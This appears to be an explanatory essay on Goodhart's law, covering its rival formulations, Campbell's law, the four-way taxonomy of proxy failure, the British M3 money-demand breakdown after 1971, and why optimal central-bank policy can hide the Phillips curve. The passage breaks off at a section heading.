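# Goodhart's law and its limits: which failures of measurement count as the law

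## What the law says and what is in dispute

Goodhart's law is the observation that a number tends to become a worse guide once people use it to control, reward or choose. The usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England and first stated it, in different words, in a 1975 remark about monetary policy. People now invoke it in discussions of school tests, police statistics, scientific citations and the training of AI systems.

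People disagree about which failures of measurement count as Goodhart's law, though few doubt that such failures happen. The disputed questions are whether somebody has to be gaming the measure, whether the measure has to be a target at all, and whether a measure that was poor from the start counts.

In this report, the *goal* is what the person or system using a measure wants. The *measure*, or *proxy*, is an observable quantity that stands in for the goal, as an exam mark stands in for learning. A measure becomes a *target* when somebody is told to raise it, lower it or hold it steady, or gains by doing so. *Pressure* is broader than targeting and covers any use of a measure that favours some of its values over others, whether by reward, selection, training or policy. The *regulator* is whoever applies the pressure, and the *agent* is whoever or whatever the measure rewards or selects.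 An agent need not have intentions.

### The rival wordings

Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The sentence comes from a paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, which most people now cite from its reprint, *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). The regularity that collapses is a relationship between two things, in this case between the quantity of money and the incomes and prices that central banks cared about. Goodhart did not think of the sentence as a theory, and called it a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on "just some limited empirical observation" in a first-person encyclopedia entry, which a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018).

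The familiar version came two decades later, from another field. Keith Hoskin, in a 1996 chapter on the history of accountability, stated the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern tightened Hoskin's wording in a 1997 article about the auditing of British universities. McIntyre (2000), a Cambridge page that traces this history, describes Strathern's version as more succinct and more general than Goodhart's.

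Strathern's version is more general than Goodhart's, and its subject is slightly different, since it concerns the usefulness of a single number rather than a link between two quantities. Her example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less you can learn from it about any particular student. This could happen without any cheating or decline in learning, because the grade would stop distinguishing between students even if they all really reached the standard.

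Davies's main complaint in *goodhart as epistemologist* is that Strathern's wording replaces "statistical regularity" with "measure". A thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room, and targeting the temperature doesn't make it a bad measure of what the thermostat controls. The number of smallpox infections is also a very good guide to whether a campaign against smallpox is succeeding. Strathern's wording, taken literally, is false in both cases. Goodhart's doesn't apply to them, because the target is the quantity of interest itself and not a proxy for it. Davies concludes that the law is a warning against targeting something you merely believe to be related to what you want. The thermostat seems to be the better example, because a campaign can count only reported infections, and a district officer who earns a bonus for reporting none has a reason to stop looking. Davies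 allows for this by treating gaming as a separate problem, wider and more complicated than the one Goodhart had in mind.

In the encyclopedia entry, Goodhart himself wrote that Strathern had "restated the same concept". He also tied the law to incentives, explaining that people adjust their behaviour to meet the target, and that the authorities, wanting to show success, may change their own behaviour or ignore it when they see others manipulating the result. His 1975 sentence does not mention gaming, but his later explanations rely on it, so his own account does not settle what the law covers.

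Other versions drop the target. Parker, in *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, defines the law as the observation that measuring something inherently changes behaviour. McIntyre's page likewise compares it to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, on the grounds that measuring a system usually disturbs it. By this loose definition, someone walking more after buying a step counter counts as an instance of Goodhart's law, even if the step count remains accurate and they bought the counter in order to walk more.

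### Campbell's law

The American social psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar idea by studying government programmes. His law, in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), is that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it, and the more apt it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

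The second half of Campbell's law has no counterpart in Goodhart's sentence. Campbell illustrated it with police "clearance rates", the share of crimes that a department solves. Departments under pressure to raise the rate could delay recording complaints until they had solved them, which makes the statistic unreliable. But Campbell also reported, citing earlier fieldwork by Jerome Skolnick, that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. Correcting the figures afterwards would not undo this damage to criminal justice.

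Campbell also compared Chicago's vote count with its census. People there trusted the census more, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had hardly any. Campbell thought they were right to, because votes decided jobs, money and power, while until recently nobody had used the census figures for political decisions. He called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal", so neither law began with much systematic support.

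Campbell has the better claim to priority. Jeff Rodamar of the US Department of Education argued this in 2018 in the magazine *Significance*, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, agree with the qualifier "arguably". The dates support Rodamar, since Campbell presented a version of his paper at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974, the year before Goodhart spoke in Sydney. Campbell had also expressed an early form of the idea in a 1971 paper, later published as *Methods for the Experimenting Society* (1991). He proposed letting welfare recipients rate the services they received, and warned that if the ratings came to matter to government, they would attract the same abuses as elections, including ballot-box stuffing. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, treats the two men's discoveries as independent.

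The difference in content between Goodhart's law and Campbell's law matters more than which came first. The blog post *Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different* describes Goodhart's law as being about the value of a measure, and Campbell's as being about the social pressure and corruption that a measure causes. It also quotes Cat Hicks as saying that people in the technology industry who cite Goodhart mostly mean Campbell, which is probably true well beyond that industry.

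### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant tried to replace the slogans with a definition. A *Goodhart effect*, in their sense, occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In their basic model a system can be in many possible states. The regulator cares about the goal value *G* of each state but can see only the proxy value *M*, and so accepts only states where *M* is at or above some threshold *c*. Raising *c* means applying more pressure. They distinguish four types:

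- *Regressional*: the proxy is the goal plus noise, so choosing high scores also chooses lucky noise.
- *Extremal*: pressure pushes the system into unusual territory, where the old relationship no longer holds.
- *Causal*: the regulator's own action breaks the link, as when someone sites windmills by a model of wind speed and builds so many that they change the wind.
- *Adversarial*: an agent with different aims breaks the link.

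Only the adversarial type requires a second party with its own agenda. Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories do not match what Goodhart and Campbell originally discussed. The list also fits a little awkwardly with their own definition, which requires optimisation to cause a collapse. In the regressional type, the noise was there before any optimisation, which is why people dispute whether that type belongs.

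### A narrow reading and a broad one

Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, points out that people buy wedding rings shortly before they marry, and that many couples have children a year or so later, so ring sales predict births. If a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings or have children without marrying, and the births would still happen. The pattern was real, but it depended on customs that held while nobody restricted ring sales.

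This is Goodhart's law on the *narrow reading*, which covers only relationships that get worse because somebody uses the measure for control. *Gaming* means deliberately moving the measure by means that do not serve the goal, and nobody in the story does that. The couples want to get married and have no interest in the sales figures.

In a variant of the story, a health ministry leaves the jewellers alone and uses ring sales only to decide which town gets a new maternity ward. The ward goes to a town with three large jewellers, most of whose customers live somewhere else. Ring sales in a town were always a poor guide to births there, and the decision did not change that. A gap between measure and goal that exists before any pressure, and does not depend on it, is called *mismeasurement*. On the *broad reading*, the law covers any shortfall from the goal that comes from optimising an imperfect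 measure, so it covers this case. On the narrow reading it does not, because the ministry chose a bad measure and no relationship collapsed.

Economists tend towards the narrow reading, partly because it closely resembles the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated under one policy cannot be used to predict the results of another, because people change their behaviour when policy changes. Steele regards Goodhart's law as the more pessimistic of the two, because Lucas offered a remedy, which is to build people's likely reactions into the model. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) apply that remedy in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, and their version of the law is narrower still. In their model the original data are clean, and the problem comes entirely from people who later manipulate the formula's inputs.

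The broad reading is common in recent mathematical work. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study what happens to a goal as someone pushes an imperfect measure of it ever higher. They call the law *weak* if the extra pushing is useless for the goal and *strong* if it does harm. Which one applies depends on how often very large discrepancies between measure and goal occur, and neither requires an agent who games the measure. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes the stronger claim that if the measure leaves out features that matter, optimisation will sacrifice any amount of them for a tiny gain in the measure.

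There is a good case for applying the law to misspecified measures. A ministry that uses ring sales to place one maternity ward wastes one ward, but a ministry that ran its whole maternity service by them would close wards in towns full of pregnant women. The measure has the same flaw in both cases, but the damage grows with the pressure put on it, and that is surely part of what people want the law to warn them about. However, *Take Goodhart Seriously* also holds that such misspecification is inevitable in practice. If so, every measure that anyone optimises hard falls under the law, and the name no longer distinguishes one kind of failure from another.

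*Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2020) differs from both readings by defining the law as a mistake in the regulator's reasoning, that of trying to influence something that correlates with the goal but does not reliably cause it. The ring restriction qualifies because rings never caused births, but the maternity ward does not, because the ministry was not trying to influence ring sales.

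### Five questions

Much of the disagreement becomes easier to handle if one stops asking whether a case "is" Goodhart's law and asks narrower things about it.

1. *Was there a working relationship between measure and goal beforehand?* If not, nothing was there to collapse.
2. *Did anyone use the measure to reward, select or steer?* Two rather different activities hide in this one. *Selection* means choosing among existing options by their scores and leaving the options as they are, as the ministry did with the towns. *Intervention* means acting on the system so that the scores or their causes change, as the government did with the rings.
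3. *Did that use make the relationship worse?* This is usually the hardest to answer, because relationships also drift for other reasons. Goodhart granted that the oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 might have loosened the monetary ones anyway.
4. *Did anyone respond to the measure, and deliberately?* People may change their behaviour without a thought for the number, as the ringless couples did.
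5. *Is there a goal distinct from the measure?* For the thermostat there is not.

Under the narrow reading, a failure counts as Goodhart's law only if a relationship once worked, using it made it less reliable, and the goal was something separate. It doesn't matter whether anybody gamed the measure. Under the broad reading, it is enough that somebody optimised a measure distinct from the goal and the result fell short.

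The answers matter in practice because a fix for one kind of failure can be useless or harmful for another. A bad measure needs replacing with one closer to the goal, so the ministry should count births. Inspecting jewellers for cheating would not help, because none are cheating. Manheim therefore treats specifying better metrics and stopping people from exploiting existing ones as separate jobs.

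Replacing a gamed measure with a better one may help only until people learn to manipulate the new one too. The remedy is to make manipulation harder or to allow for it. Hennessy and Goodhart show how the allowance could work. Suppose a lender's formula adds 2 points for each unit of some quantity that applicants report, and that faking *a* units costs an applicant the equivalent of 2*a*² points. The applicant gains 2*a* − 2*a*², which is greatest at half a unit, so everyone fakes half a unit and every score is 1 point too high. The lender can subtract 1 point from every score to make its predictions accurate again. This correction is exact because the lender knows the cost of faking and the cost is the same for everyone. Applicants still bear that cost, even though faking no longer misleads the lender.

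Neither repair is needed when the shortfall comes from luck in the selection. An employer who hires the top scorer on a noisy test will usually find that the new employee is not quite as good as the score suggested, since part of the score was luck. But Manheim and Garrabrant note that, with this kind of noise, high-scoring options can still be expected to do better on the goal than options chosen without regard to score. The employer should keep using the test and expect top scorers to do somewhat worse than their scores suggest. An employer who mistakes the shortfall for cheating and drops the test will probably hire worse people next time.

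## British money in the early 1970s, the case that gave the law its name

The regularity behind Goodhart's remark was a *demand-for-money equation*, which uses incomes, the level of prices and interest rates to predict how much money people and companies will choose to hold. "Demand" here means the amount of wealth they choose to keep as cash or in a bank account when they could buy something useful with it or earn more elsewhere. Goodhart and Crockett, in *The importance of money* (1970), describe people as weighing the convenience of being able to pay for things against the goods or other assets they give up. People therefore tend to hold more money when incomes or prices rise, because their bills are bigger, and less when other savings pay better.

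The amount of money in a country depends on what one counts. *M1*, or narrow money, is cash plus bank deposits that the owner can spend at once. *M3*, or broad money, adds time deposits, which pay interest and which the owner agrees to leave in the bank for a while. These include very large deposits by companies and *certificates of deposit*, which are receipts for large deposits that the owner can sell. Almost all the problems after 1971 arose in the part of M3 that M1 leaves out.

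### Why the Bank wanted a stable equation

Inflation made interest rates hard to interpret. Borrowing at 10% is expensive if borrowers expect prices to rise by 3% a year and cheap if they expect 15%, and nobody can observe what they expect. The Bank of England's *Reflections on the conduct of monetary policy* (1978), a lecture by its Governor, gives this as the reason for turning to the quantity of money as a better guide.

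To use M3 as a guide, the Bank needed to know how much growth was normal. In its 1974 estimates, a 1% rise in real spending eventually raised M3 by about 0.45%, and a 1% rise in prices raised it by 1%. If real spending grew by 3% a year and prices by 5%, with interest rates steady, M3 should have grown by about 6.4%. Growth of 12% would then have been a warning that spending or prices were rising too fast, or soon would be.

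The equations also seemed to show how to bring the growth back down. Fforde (1982), in *Setting monetary objectives*, recalls that they pointed to a reliable link between M3 and interest rates, so the Bank could expect to control M3 without painfully large changes in rates. The Bank welcomed this because it wanted to abolish its direct limits on bank lending.

All of this depended on the relationship remaining stable. British economists had only recently become able to test this. *A transactions demand for money* notes that the country lacked comprehensive money statistics until the 1960s. By the end of that decade they seemed to have found a stable relationship, as American economists had before them.

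### The 1974 test

Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a Bank research paper of 1974, fitted equations to data from the last quarter of 1963 to the third quarter of 1971, and then used them to forecast the next ten quarters. The basic form was

ln *M*ₜ = *b*₀ + *b*₁ ln *Y*ₜ + *b*₂ ln *P*ₜ + *b*₃ ln(1 + *r*ₜ) + *γ* ln *M*ₜ₋₁

where *M* is the money stock, *Y* real spending, *P* the price level, *r* the interest rate on some rival asset such as a government bond, and *t* the quarter. Because the variables are in logarithms, one can read *b*₁ and *b*₂ as percentage effects. The last term allows for people adjusting slowly. For M3, *γ* was about 0.64, so people closed about 36% of any gap between the money they had and the money they wanted in the first quarter, and a little under 85% of it within a year. A 1% rise in real spending therefore raised M3 by only 0.16% at first,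 and by 0.16 ÷ (1 − 0.64), or about 0.45%, in the end.

If the equations still worked, about 95% of the outcomes should have fallen within two standard errors of the forecast, so one would expect at most one of the ten quarters to fall outside that range. Hacche found that M3 was significantly higher than predicted in eight of the ten, while M1 differed significantly from its forecast in only two. Over the whole period M1 grew by about 20%, M3 by about 75%, and companies' holdings of M3 by about 100%. The test was fairly lenient, because Hacche used the true figure for the previous quarter in each new forecast, which stopped the errors from accumulating.

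The relationship was less solid beforehand than its later fame suggests. In the M3 equation for 1963 to 1971, the effect of real spending was not statistically distinguishable from zero, partly because Hacche used quarter-to-quarter changes, which make the relationship look weaker. Hacche put the long-run effect at 0.45, while an earlier Bank paper by Lionel Price had put it at about 1.8 or 2.5, depending on the interest rate used. Differences in data and method explain some of that gap, but the M3 "regularity" was probably loose if two Bank economists could reach such different estimates within about two years.

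### How the 1971 reform changed the banks

Hacche accepted that the equations might have been wrong from the start, but he thought it more likely that the banks had changed. In September 1971 the Bank introduced a reform called *Competition and credit control*. Until then the clearing banks, the large high-street banks, had agreed among themselves what interest to pay, and on deposit accounts they paid 2 percentage points below the Bank's own rate. Official ceilings also limited their lending, so even without the agreement they had little reason to compete for deposits. The reform ended both the ceilings and the agreement.

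The clearing banks began to bid for large deposits and to issue certificates of deposit in their own names. The value of sterling certificates held outside the banks rose from about £420 million in September 1971 to £1,470 million at the end of 1972. Companies with spare cash now had a good reason to keep it in a form that counted as M3.

This explains why the M1 equation kept working, since M1 contained none of these deposits. The forecasts for individuals' M3 holdings, which were estimated without certificates, also did well until early 1973. Hacche found it harder to explain why those forecasts then went wrong too.

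Part of the growth in M3 was circular. Banks lent to their best corporate customers at 1 percentage point above a base rate that they were slow to change, while the rates they paid on large deposits followed the market. A company that borrowed £1 million at 9% and deposited it at 9.5% would make £5,000 a year and add £1 million to M3 without anyone spending more. Goodhart (2014) calls this the "merry-go-round" in *Competition and Credit Control*. He quotes an official analysis of six months of 1973 in which M3 grew by £3.7 billion, about £1 billion more than officials had forecast. The merry-go-round accounted for perhaps a third of the forecast error, so it was a small part of the total growth.

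Hacche then tried to repair the equation by adding the interest rate on large deposits, which should have helped if depositors had begun to respond to it. For the new rate, Hacche used the rate on certificates of deposit, set to zero before the reform. Hacche refitted the equations on data to the end of 1972, which left five quarters to forecast. Without the new rate, the M3 equation stopped making sense, because *γ* rose above 1, which implies that money holdings would never settle after a disturbance. With it, *γ* was 0.82, the new rate had a significant effect, and the equation missed significantly in one of the five quarters, compared with three for the old equation.

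This is decent evidence for Hacche's explanation, though somewhat weaker than it looks. Hacche tried four versions of the new variable and chose one partly by how well it forecast, so the forecasts were not an independent check. The refitted equation covered only five quarters of the new system, during which a tax loophole also made certificates attractive. Adding the new rate also changed the other coefficients a good deal, and Hacche accepted that the rate could not explain all of the original failure.

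### A rival explanation

Michael Artis and Mervyn Lewis had offered a different account in *The Banker* in March 1974. As Hacche describes it, they thought that people's wish to hold money had not changed, and that in 1972 and 1973 there was more money than people wanted to hold. *The stability of money demand functions* explains that unless people adjust very quickly, the money they hold in a given quarter can differ from the amount they want to hold, so a correct equation for money demand will appear to fail.

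Hacche objected that if there was too much money, the excess should also have appeared in M1, and in individuals' holdings during 1972. He found it strange that companies were borrowing so heavily from banks if they already had more money than they wanted. He also thought it unclear how an excess could have arisen, since the Bank only influenced the quantity of money through interest rates and did not fix it.

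The point about company borrowing seems the strongest, and Hacche can readily explain some of that borrowing by the merry-go-round. The point about how an excess could arise seems the weakest, because a bank creates a deposit when it makes a loan. Banks newly free of lending ceilings could therefore have expanded the money supply without the Bank of England deciding that they should.

The two accounts had different implications for inflation. The surge in M3 was no great cause for alarm if companies wanted to hold the extra deposits, but if they did not, they would eventually spend the money and push prices up. Inflation later rose to a peak of over 25%. Congdon (2016) treats rapid growth in broad money as the underlying cause of the boom of the early 1970s, and thinks policymakers were wrong to stop watching it. Fforde replies that the rise in energy prices was a very important cause of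 the later inflation, and that wage indexation made it worse. Goodhart still believes that much of the rise in M3 was artificial and mattered little to the real economy, but grants that monetary conditions aided the boom.

If Congdon is right, the measure was a good warning of inflation in the founding case of Goodhart's law. The equation for how much money people hold, given their spending, did fail, but it can fail even when a surge in money still leads to inflation. Hacche's forecasts cannot settle who is right, because they do not cover what people later do with the money.

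### M3 failed before it became a target

M3 became unreliable as a measure before it became a published target, the reverse of the order in the law's popular wording. The equation began failing at the end of 1971. Goodhart made his famous remark at a conference that *A Select Bibliography of Published Research by the Reserve Bank of Australia* dates to July 1975. *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (Hotson, 2010) dates the first published target for M3 to July 1976, with a target range for a sterling version following in December as part of an agreement with the International Monetary Fund.

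M3 may have been an informal target before that. In his 1978 lecture, the Governor described the 1971 reform as a plan to control the growth of the monetary aggregates through interest rates, and called control of that growth an "internal aim" in the years before 1976. Fforde writes that M3 became a fairly strong constraint on policy after 1973. *The long road to 1981*, a historical study based on official papers, finds that the authorities seemed to care little about any form of monetary control until 1974. Even if targeting began with the 1971 reform, it hardly had time to cause the damage, because M3 was already significantly above its forecast in the last quarter of 1971, the first full quarter of the new system.

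By the time M3 became a published target, officials knew that its equation did not work. Hotson, who worked at the Bank on monetary policy, cites an internal note from 1977 reporting that "no obvious simple, single equation" for M3 existed, while the M1 equation had held up reasonably well. The government used M3 because its growth could be calculated as government borrowing, minus the government debt sold outside the banks, plus bank lending and flows from abroad. A limit on M3 was therefore also a way to restrain the government's deficit, and Hotson describes the system as "a conceit intended to shackle the state's spending bureaucracies".

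Nobody seems to have been gaming M3 in the years when the equation broke. The banks wanted market share. The companies on the merry-go-round acted deliberately, but they did it for the interest and would have done the same if the Bank had never published a figure for M3.

A later control led to something closer to gaming. At the end of 1973 the Bank introduced the "corset", as it became known, which penalised banks for adding too many interest-bearing deposits. Goodhart devised it after the Prime Minister, Edward Heath, demanded a way to slow monetary growth without higher interest rates, and says he wrote the proposal "in a deeply cynical spirit". The name was a colleague's joke about an external constraint that hides internal flab. Fforde writes that by about 1980, when the corset was again in force, businesses were finding ways to borrow and lend outside the controls, at home and abroad,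 and there was less confidence that such controls did more than make the target figure look better. When the government abolished them that summer, M3 grew unusually fast for some months as this borrowing and lending returned to the banks. The popular version of the law describes this episode rather well, but it happened five years after Goodhart stated the law, so it can't be the case he meant.

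### Whether control or deregulation broke the equation

If the Bank had freed the banks in 1971 and then never looked at M3 again, the equation would almost certainly have failed in much the same way, because companies would still have moved their spare cash into the newly attractive deposits. Canada's experience supports this. Canada ended a similar interest-rate agreement among its banks in 1967, and Hacche notes that money there departed from past patterns in a similar way over the next two years. Canada did not publish a monetary target until 1975.

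*On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, reports the more general argument that stable links between money and income may be a by-product of financial regulation. If so, the British equation looked stable because controls restricted the banks, and it failed when the Bank removed those controls. Goodhart's wording suggests the opposite, that a regularity fails when somebody applies pressure to it.

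But control also played some part in the breakdown. The Bank had used its equations to argue for the reform that destroyed the relationship they described. Its estimates from 1970 showed that imposing lending ceilings had no significant effect on M3, and in 1971 it told the Treasury, in effect, that lifting them should make little difference either. Goodhart now says that might have been true if the Bank had not abolished the banks' interest-rate agreement at the same time. One of the Bank's older instruments, which the reform extended to all banks, also made things worse. The Bank could require banks to lodge "special deposits" with it, to leave them short of funds. In practice this narrowed the gap between lending and deposit rates, which made the merry-go-round more profitable.

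Goodhart and Lewis recount in *Michael John Artis* that, years before the reform, Artis had also suggested that tight monetary policy could itself cause such shifts, by encouraging the growth of lenders outside the banking system and so changing how much money people want to hold. Something like this happened under the ceilings of the 1960s, when business moved away from the clearing banks. Some of the growth in M3 after 1971 came from that business returning.

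On balance, deregulation looks like the main cause, so the case fits poorly with the narrow reading, which requires the relationship to get worse because somebody uses the measure for control. A less famous sentence of Goodhart's, which Steele quotes, suits the episode better because it doesn't require a target. Goodhart wrote that past statistical relationships depended on the policy the authorities were pursuing at the time, so nobody could be sure they would continue if the policy changed.

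The right response for the Bank depended on what had ruined M3. If steering by M3 had ruined it, M1 would presumably have failed too once the Bank steered by it, and the sensible conclusion would have been to distrust all monetary targets. If the reform had ruined it, the Bank should have switched to M1, which did not contain the affected deposits. Goodhart recommended this in February 1971, before the reform began, warning that M3 would mislead the Bank because people would move money into it for reasons of little importance to the economy. The Treasury received a much weaker version of the advice, and the Bank did not switch. Fforde later doubted that M1 would have been a lasting solution, because financial innovation could change it too and the Bank did not know how far it would have to move interest rates to control it.

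### Goodhart's later account and the Lucas critique

Goodhart recalled the episode in the encyclopedia entry that contains the "throwaway line" remark. The blog's copy of that entry probably comes from the first edition of *The Encyclopedia of Central Banking* (Rochon and Rossi, 2015). The second edition (2025) also has an entry by Goodhart, titled *Goodhart's law*.

In the copied entry, Goodhart writes that each country tended to target the kind of money whose relationship with national income had been most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the chosen targets. Gerald Bouey, the governor of the Bank of Canada, supposedly said, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us."

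This would be better evidence for the law than the British episode alone. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 presumably affected every kind of money, so if the targeted kinds did worse than the rest, targeting is a plausible cause. But Goodhart gives no figures, and few of the formal targets had existed long enough by 1975 to have had such an effect. According to Hotson, West Germany was the first of these countries to publish a target, in late 1974, and the United States, Switzerland and Canada followed in 1975. Argy, Brennan and Stevens also date the general adoption of targets to about 1975, and find that most countries later changed the aggregate they targeted.

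The British choice fits the recollection only if we date it to about 1970, when, as Fforde says, M3 looked promising. By 1976 M1 had the better record. Luck could also explain the pattern. If each country picked the relationship with the best past fit, some of that fit was probably luck, so its fit would tend to worsen the most afterwards even if nobody tried to control anything.

Goodhart says the law contains the core of the Lucas critique but is somewhat more general. On Lucas's argument, a number such as *b*₃ in the M3 equation, the estimated response to interest rates, only summarises the choices people made under one set of rules, given what they expected those rules to be. It may therefore change if the rules change.

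In 1971, a company treasurer with both a deposit and an unused overdraft could pay a bill from either one, and the cheaper option depended on the gap between the lending rate and the deposit rate. Before the reform, the banks' agreement kept that gap constant, so nobody could have measured its effect from the old data. After the reform the gap narrowed, and sometimes the deposit rate was higher than the lending rate. Treasurers had the same aims as before, but at the new rates they ran up their overdrafts and kept their deposits.

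An economist following Lucas's remedy and starting from the treasurer's options could have predicted that a narrower gap would inflate M3, even without knowing by how much. But Goodhart admits that the Bank did not foresee that banks would narrow the gap, so the economist's model would also have needed an account of how banks compete.

Goodhart says that his law adds to the Lucas critique by covering the authorities, who may also act differently once they have a target to meet. The corset is a fair example, but it belongs to the period after 1973, and the Lucas critique is enough to explain most of what happened before then.

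### The regularity and the measure

The British evidence supports Davies's objection that the popular wording puts "measure" where Goodhart wrote "statistical regularity". M3 counted the same kinds of deposit after 1971 as before, and it still showed how much money companies had in the bank. But people could no longer work out the usual relationship between that total and spending, prices and interest rates.

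Davies names the wrong aggregate in *goodhart as epistemologist*. He says the measure that broke down when the authorities targeted it was M0, the monetary base, which consists mainly of notes and coin, but the Bank's evidence concerns M3. Officials and outside economists debated controlling the monetary base around 1980, but the government decided against it. Hotson recalls that the Bank's most robust equation for money demand was in fact the one that predicted demand for banknotes from consumer spending, and that the Bank used it to plan production at its printing works in Essex.

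## Inflation control, where a statistical relationship vanishes because policy works

A good thermostat can remove the statistical relationship between gas use and indoor temperature. Suppose each unit of gas a boiler burns in a day keeps a house 1°C warmer than the air outside. If the owner ran the boiler at random, the house would tend to be warmer on days of heavy gas use. A perfect thermostat set to 20°C burns 10 units when it is 10°C outside and 20 units when it is 0°C, so the house is at 20°C on both days. Someone with only these records would find no link between gas use and indoor temperature, and might wrongly conclude that gas doesn't heat the house. Each unit of gas still has the same effect, and the thermometer is still a good measure of the room's temperature.

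The economist Nick Rowe used this analogy in a series of blog posts and credits it to Milton Friedman. John Kareken and Robert Solow had already made much the same point in 1963, against Friedman's evidence that money affects incomes. They argued that if policy kept incomes perfectly steady, the link between money and incomes would disappear from the statistics even if money did affect incomes. Goodhart also wrote, in a 1989 book, that good control should push the correlation between a policy instrument and its target towards zero.

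### The Phillips curve

The *Phillips curve* relates inflation to how close an economy is to its limits. In 1958 A. W. Phillips found that British wages between 1861 and 1913 had risen faster when unemployment was low. The modern version usually relates price inflation to the *output gap*, the difference between what an economy produces and what it could sustainably produce. When output is above that sustainable level, labour and materials are scarce and firms raise their prices. Central banks rely on this relationship when they raise interest rates to reduce spending, and they use the slope of the curve to estimate how much inflation will fall for each 1% of output lost.

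By the 2010s the Phillips curve seemed to have almost disappeared. American inflation fell by only about two percentage points in the deep recession that began in 2007, and stayed below 2% when unemployment later reached a 50-year low. Some economists concluded that the curve had weakened or no longer existed. McLeay and Tenreyro (2019), in *Optimal Inflation and the Identification of the Phillips Curve*, replied that a competent central bank would produce data like these even if the curve had not weakened.

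### How good policy reverses the slope

The argument needs only two equations if people always expect inflation to be on target. The first is the Phillips curve,

π = κx + u

where π is inflation relative to its target, x is the output gap, κ is the true slope and u is a cost shock, such as a jump in the price of oil, which raises inflation at any level of output. The second describes the central bank, which dislikes missing its inflation target and dislikes output being away from its sustainable level. It chooses x to minimise

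π² + λx²

where λ is the weight it gives to output. Raising x slightly changes π by κ times as much, so the bank has done the best it can when

κπ + λx = 0, or π = −(λ/κ)x.

Combining the two equations gives x = −κu/(κ² + λ) and π = λu/(κ² + λ).

Suppose κ is 0.5 and λ is 0.25, so that x = −u and π = u/2. If the bank does nothing after an oil shock of u = 2, inflation is 2 points above target and the bank's loss is 2² = 4. It could bring inflation back to target by holding output 4% below the sustainable level, but the loss would still be 0.25 × 4² = 4. Its loss is smallest when it holds output 2% below that level, which leaves inflation 1 point above target and gives a loss of 1 + 1 = 2. After a favourable shock of the same size, output is 2% above the sustainable level and inflation is 1 point below target. An economist who plots inflation against output will therefore find a slope of −0.5,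 although the true slope is +0.5, and booms will appear to reduce inflation.

Changes in demand, such as a burst of consumer spending, would reveal the true curve because they move the economy along it. But the bank tries to cancel them, since doing so brings both inflation and output closer to its targets. If it cancels them perfectly, only cost shocks are left, and these shift the curve itself. The line the economist draws therefore reflects the bank's priorities. If the bank cared only about inflation, λ would be zero and the line would be flat.

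McLeay and Tenreyro simulated 1,000 periods of a fuller version of the model, in which expectations can move. The true slope was 0.1275, but a simple regression gave about −0.17. They then let the central bank make random mistakes, which made the curve easier to detect. When the mistakes varied as much as the cost shocks, the estimate was still negative, at −0.09. When the variance of the mistakes was 100 times as large, a regression that allowed for expected inflation recovered 0.1275.

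Economists have long understood this problem in other markets. Rognlie (2020) points out that a plot of prices against quantities traces a demand curve only if changes in supply caused the variation, and that nobody takes an upward-sloping plot as proof that demand curves don't exist. He calls the paper a "vitally important rejoinder" to those who had written off the Phillips curve.

### The curve in American data

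McLeay and Tenreyro compared quarterly US inflation, excluding food and energy, with unemployment relative to its estimated normal rate. High unemployment goes with low output, so a working Phillips curve should slope downward here. They split the data by chair of the Federal Reserve, starting each period six quarters into the chair's tenure because policy takes time to work.

| Chair | Period | Slope |
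|---|---|---|
| Martin | 1957–71 | −0.94 |
| Burns and Miller | 1971–80 | 0.21 |
| Volcker, early years | 1981–83 | −2.27 |
| Volcker, later years | 1984–88 | 0.01 |
| Greenspan | 1989–2007 | 0.15 |
| Bernanke and Yellen | 2007–18 | −0.13 |

The Phillips curve is steepest in the early 1980s, when Paul Volcker's tight policy pushed unemployment up and inflation down. As the theory predicts, the curve is absent under Alan Greenspan, when inflation was steady. But it is also absent in the 1970s, when oil shocks were large and policy was poor, so its absence alone doesn't show that policy was good.

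To recover the curve, they looked for changes in demand that the Federal Reserve does not cancel. The Fed sets one interest rate for the whole country, so it will not respond to a slump in Detroit that a boom in Dallas offsets. They pooled half-yearly figures from 28 metropolitan areas between 1990 and 2017, which gave a slope of −0.15. They then removed permanent differences between cities and anything that affected all cities equally in a given year, including the Fed's reactions and national cost shocks. The slope became −0.38, so a city with an extra percentage point of unemployment had inflation about 0.4 points lower. The steepest of their simple national estimates for roughly the same years was only −0.20.

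This is good evidence that the curve exists and that national figures understate it. *Is There a Stable Relationship between Unemployment and Future Inflation?* (Fitzgerald, Jones and colleagues, 2021) makes the same argument with city and state data going back to 1977. The size of the slope is much less certain. *The Slope of the Phillips Curve* (Furlanetto and Lepetit, 2024), a survey of the field, lists recent American estimates from −0.6 to zero. One well-known study of US states by Jonathon Hazell and colleagues found only −0.055. The estimates differ partly because they define the slope differently. Hazell's team related inflation to present and future unemployment together, whereas a slope for present unemployment alone also includes the effect of the further unemployment that usually follows.

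### Whether policy really hid it

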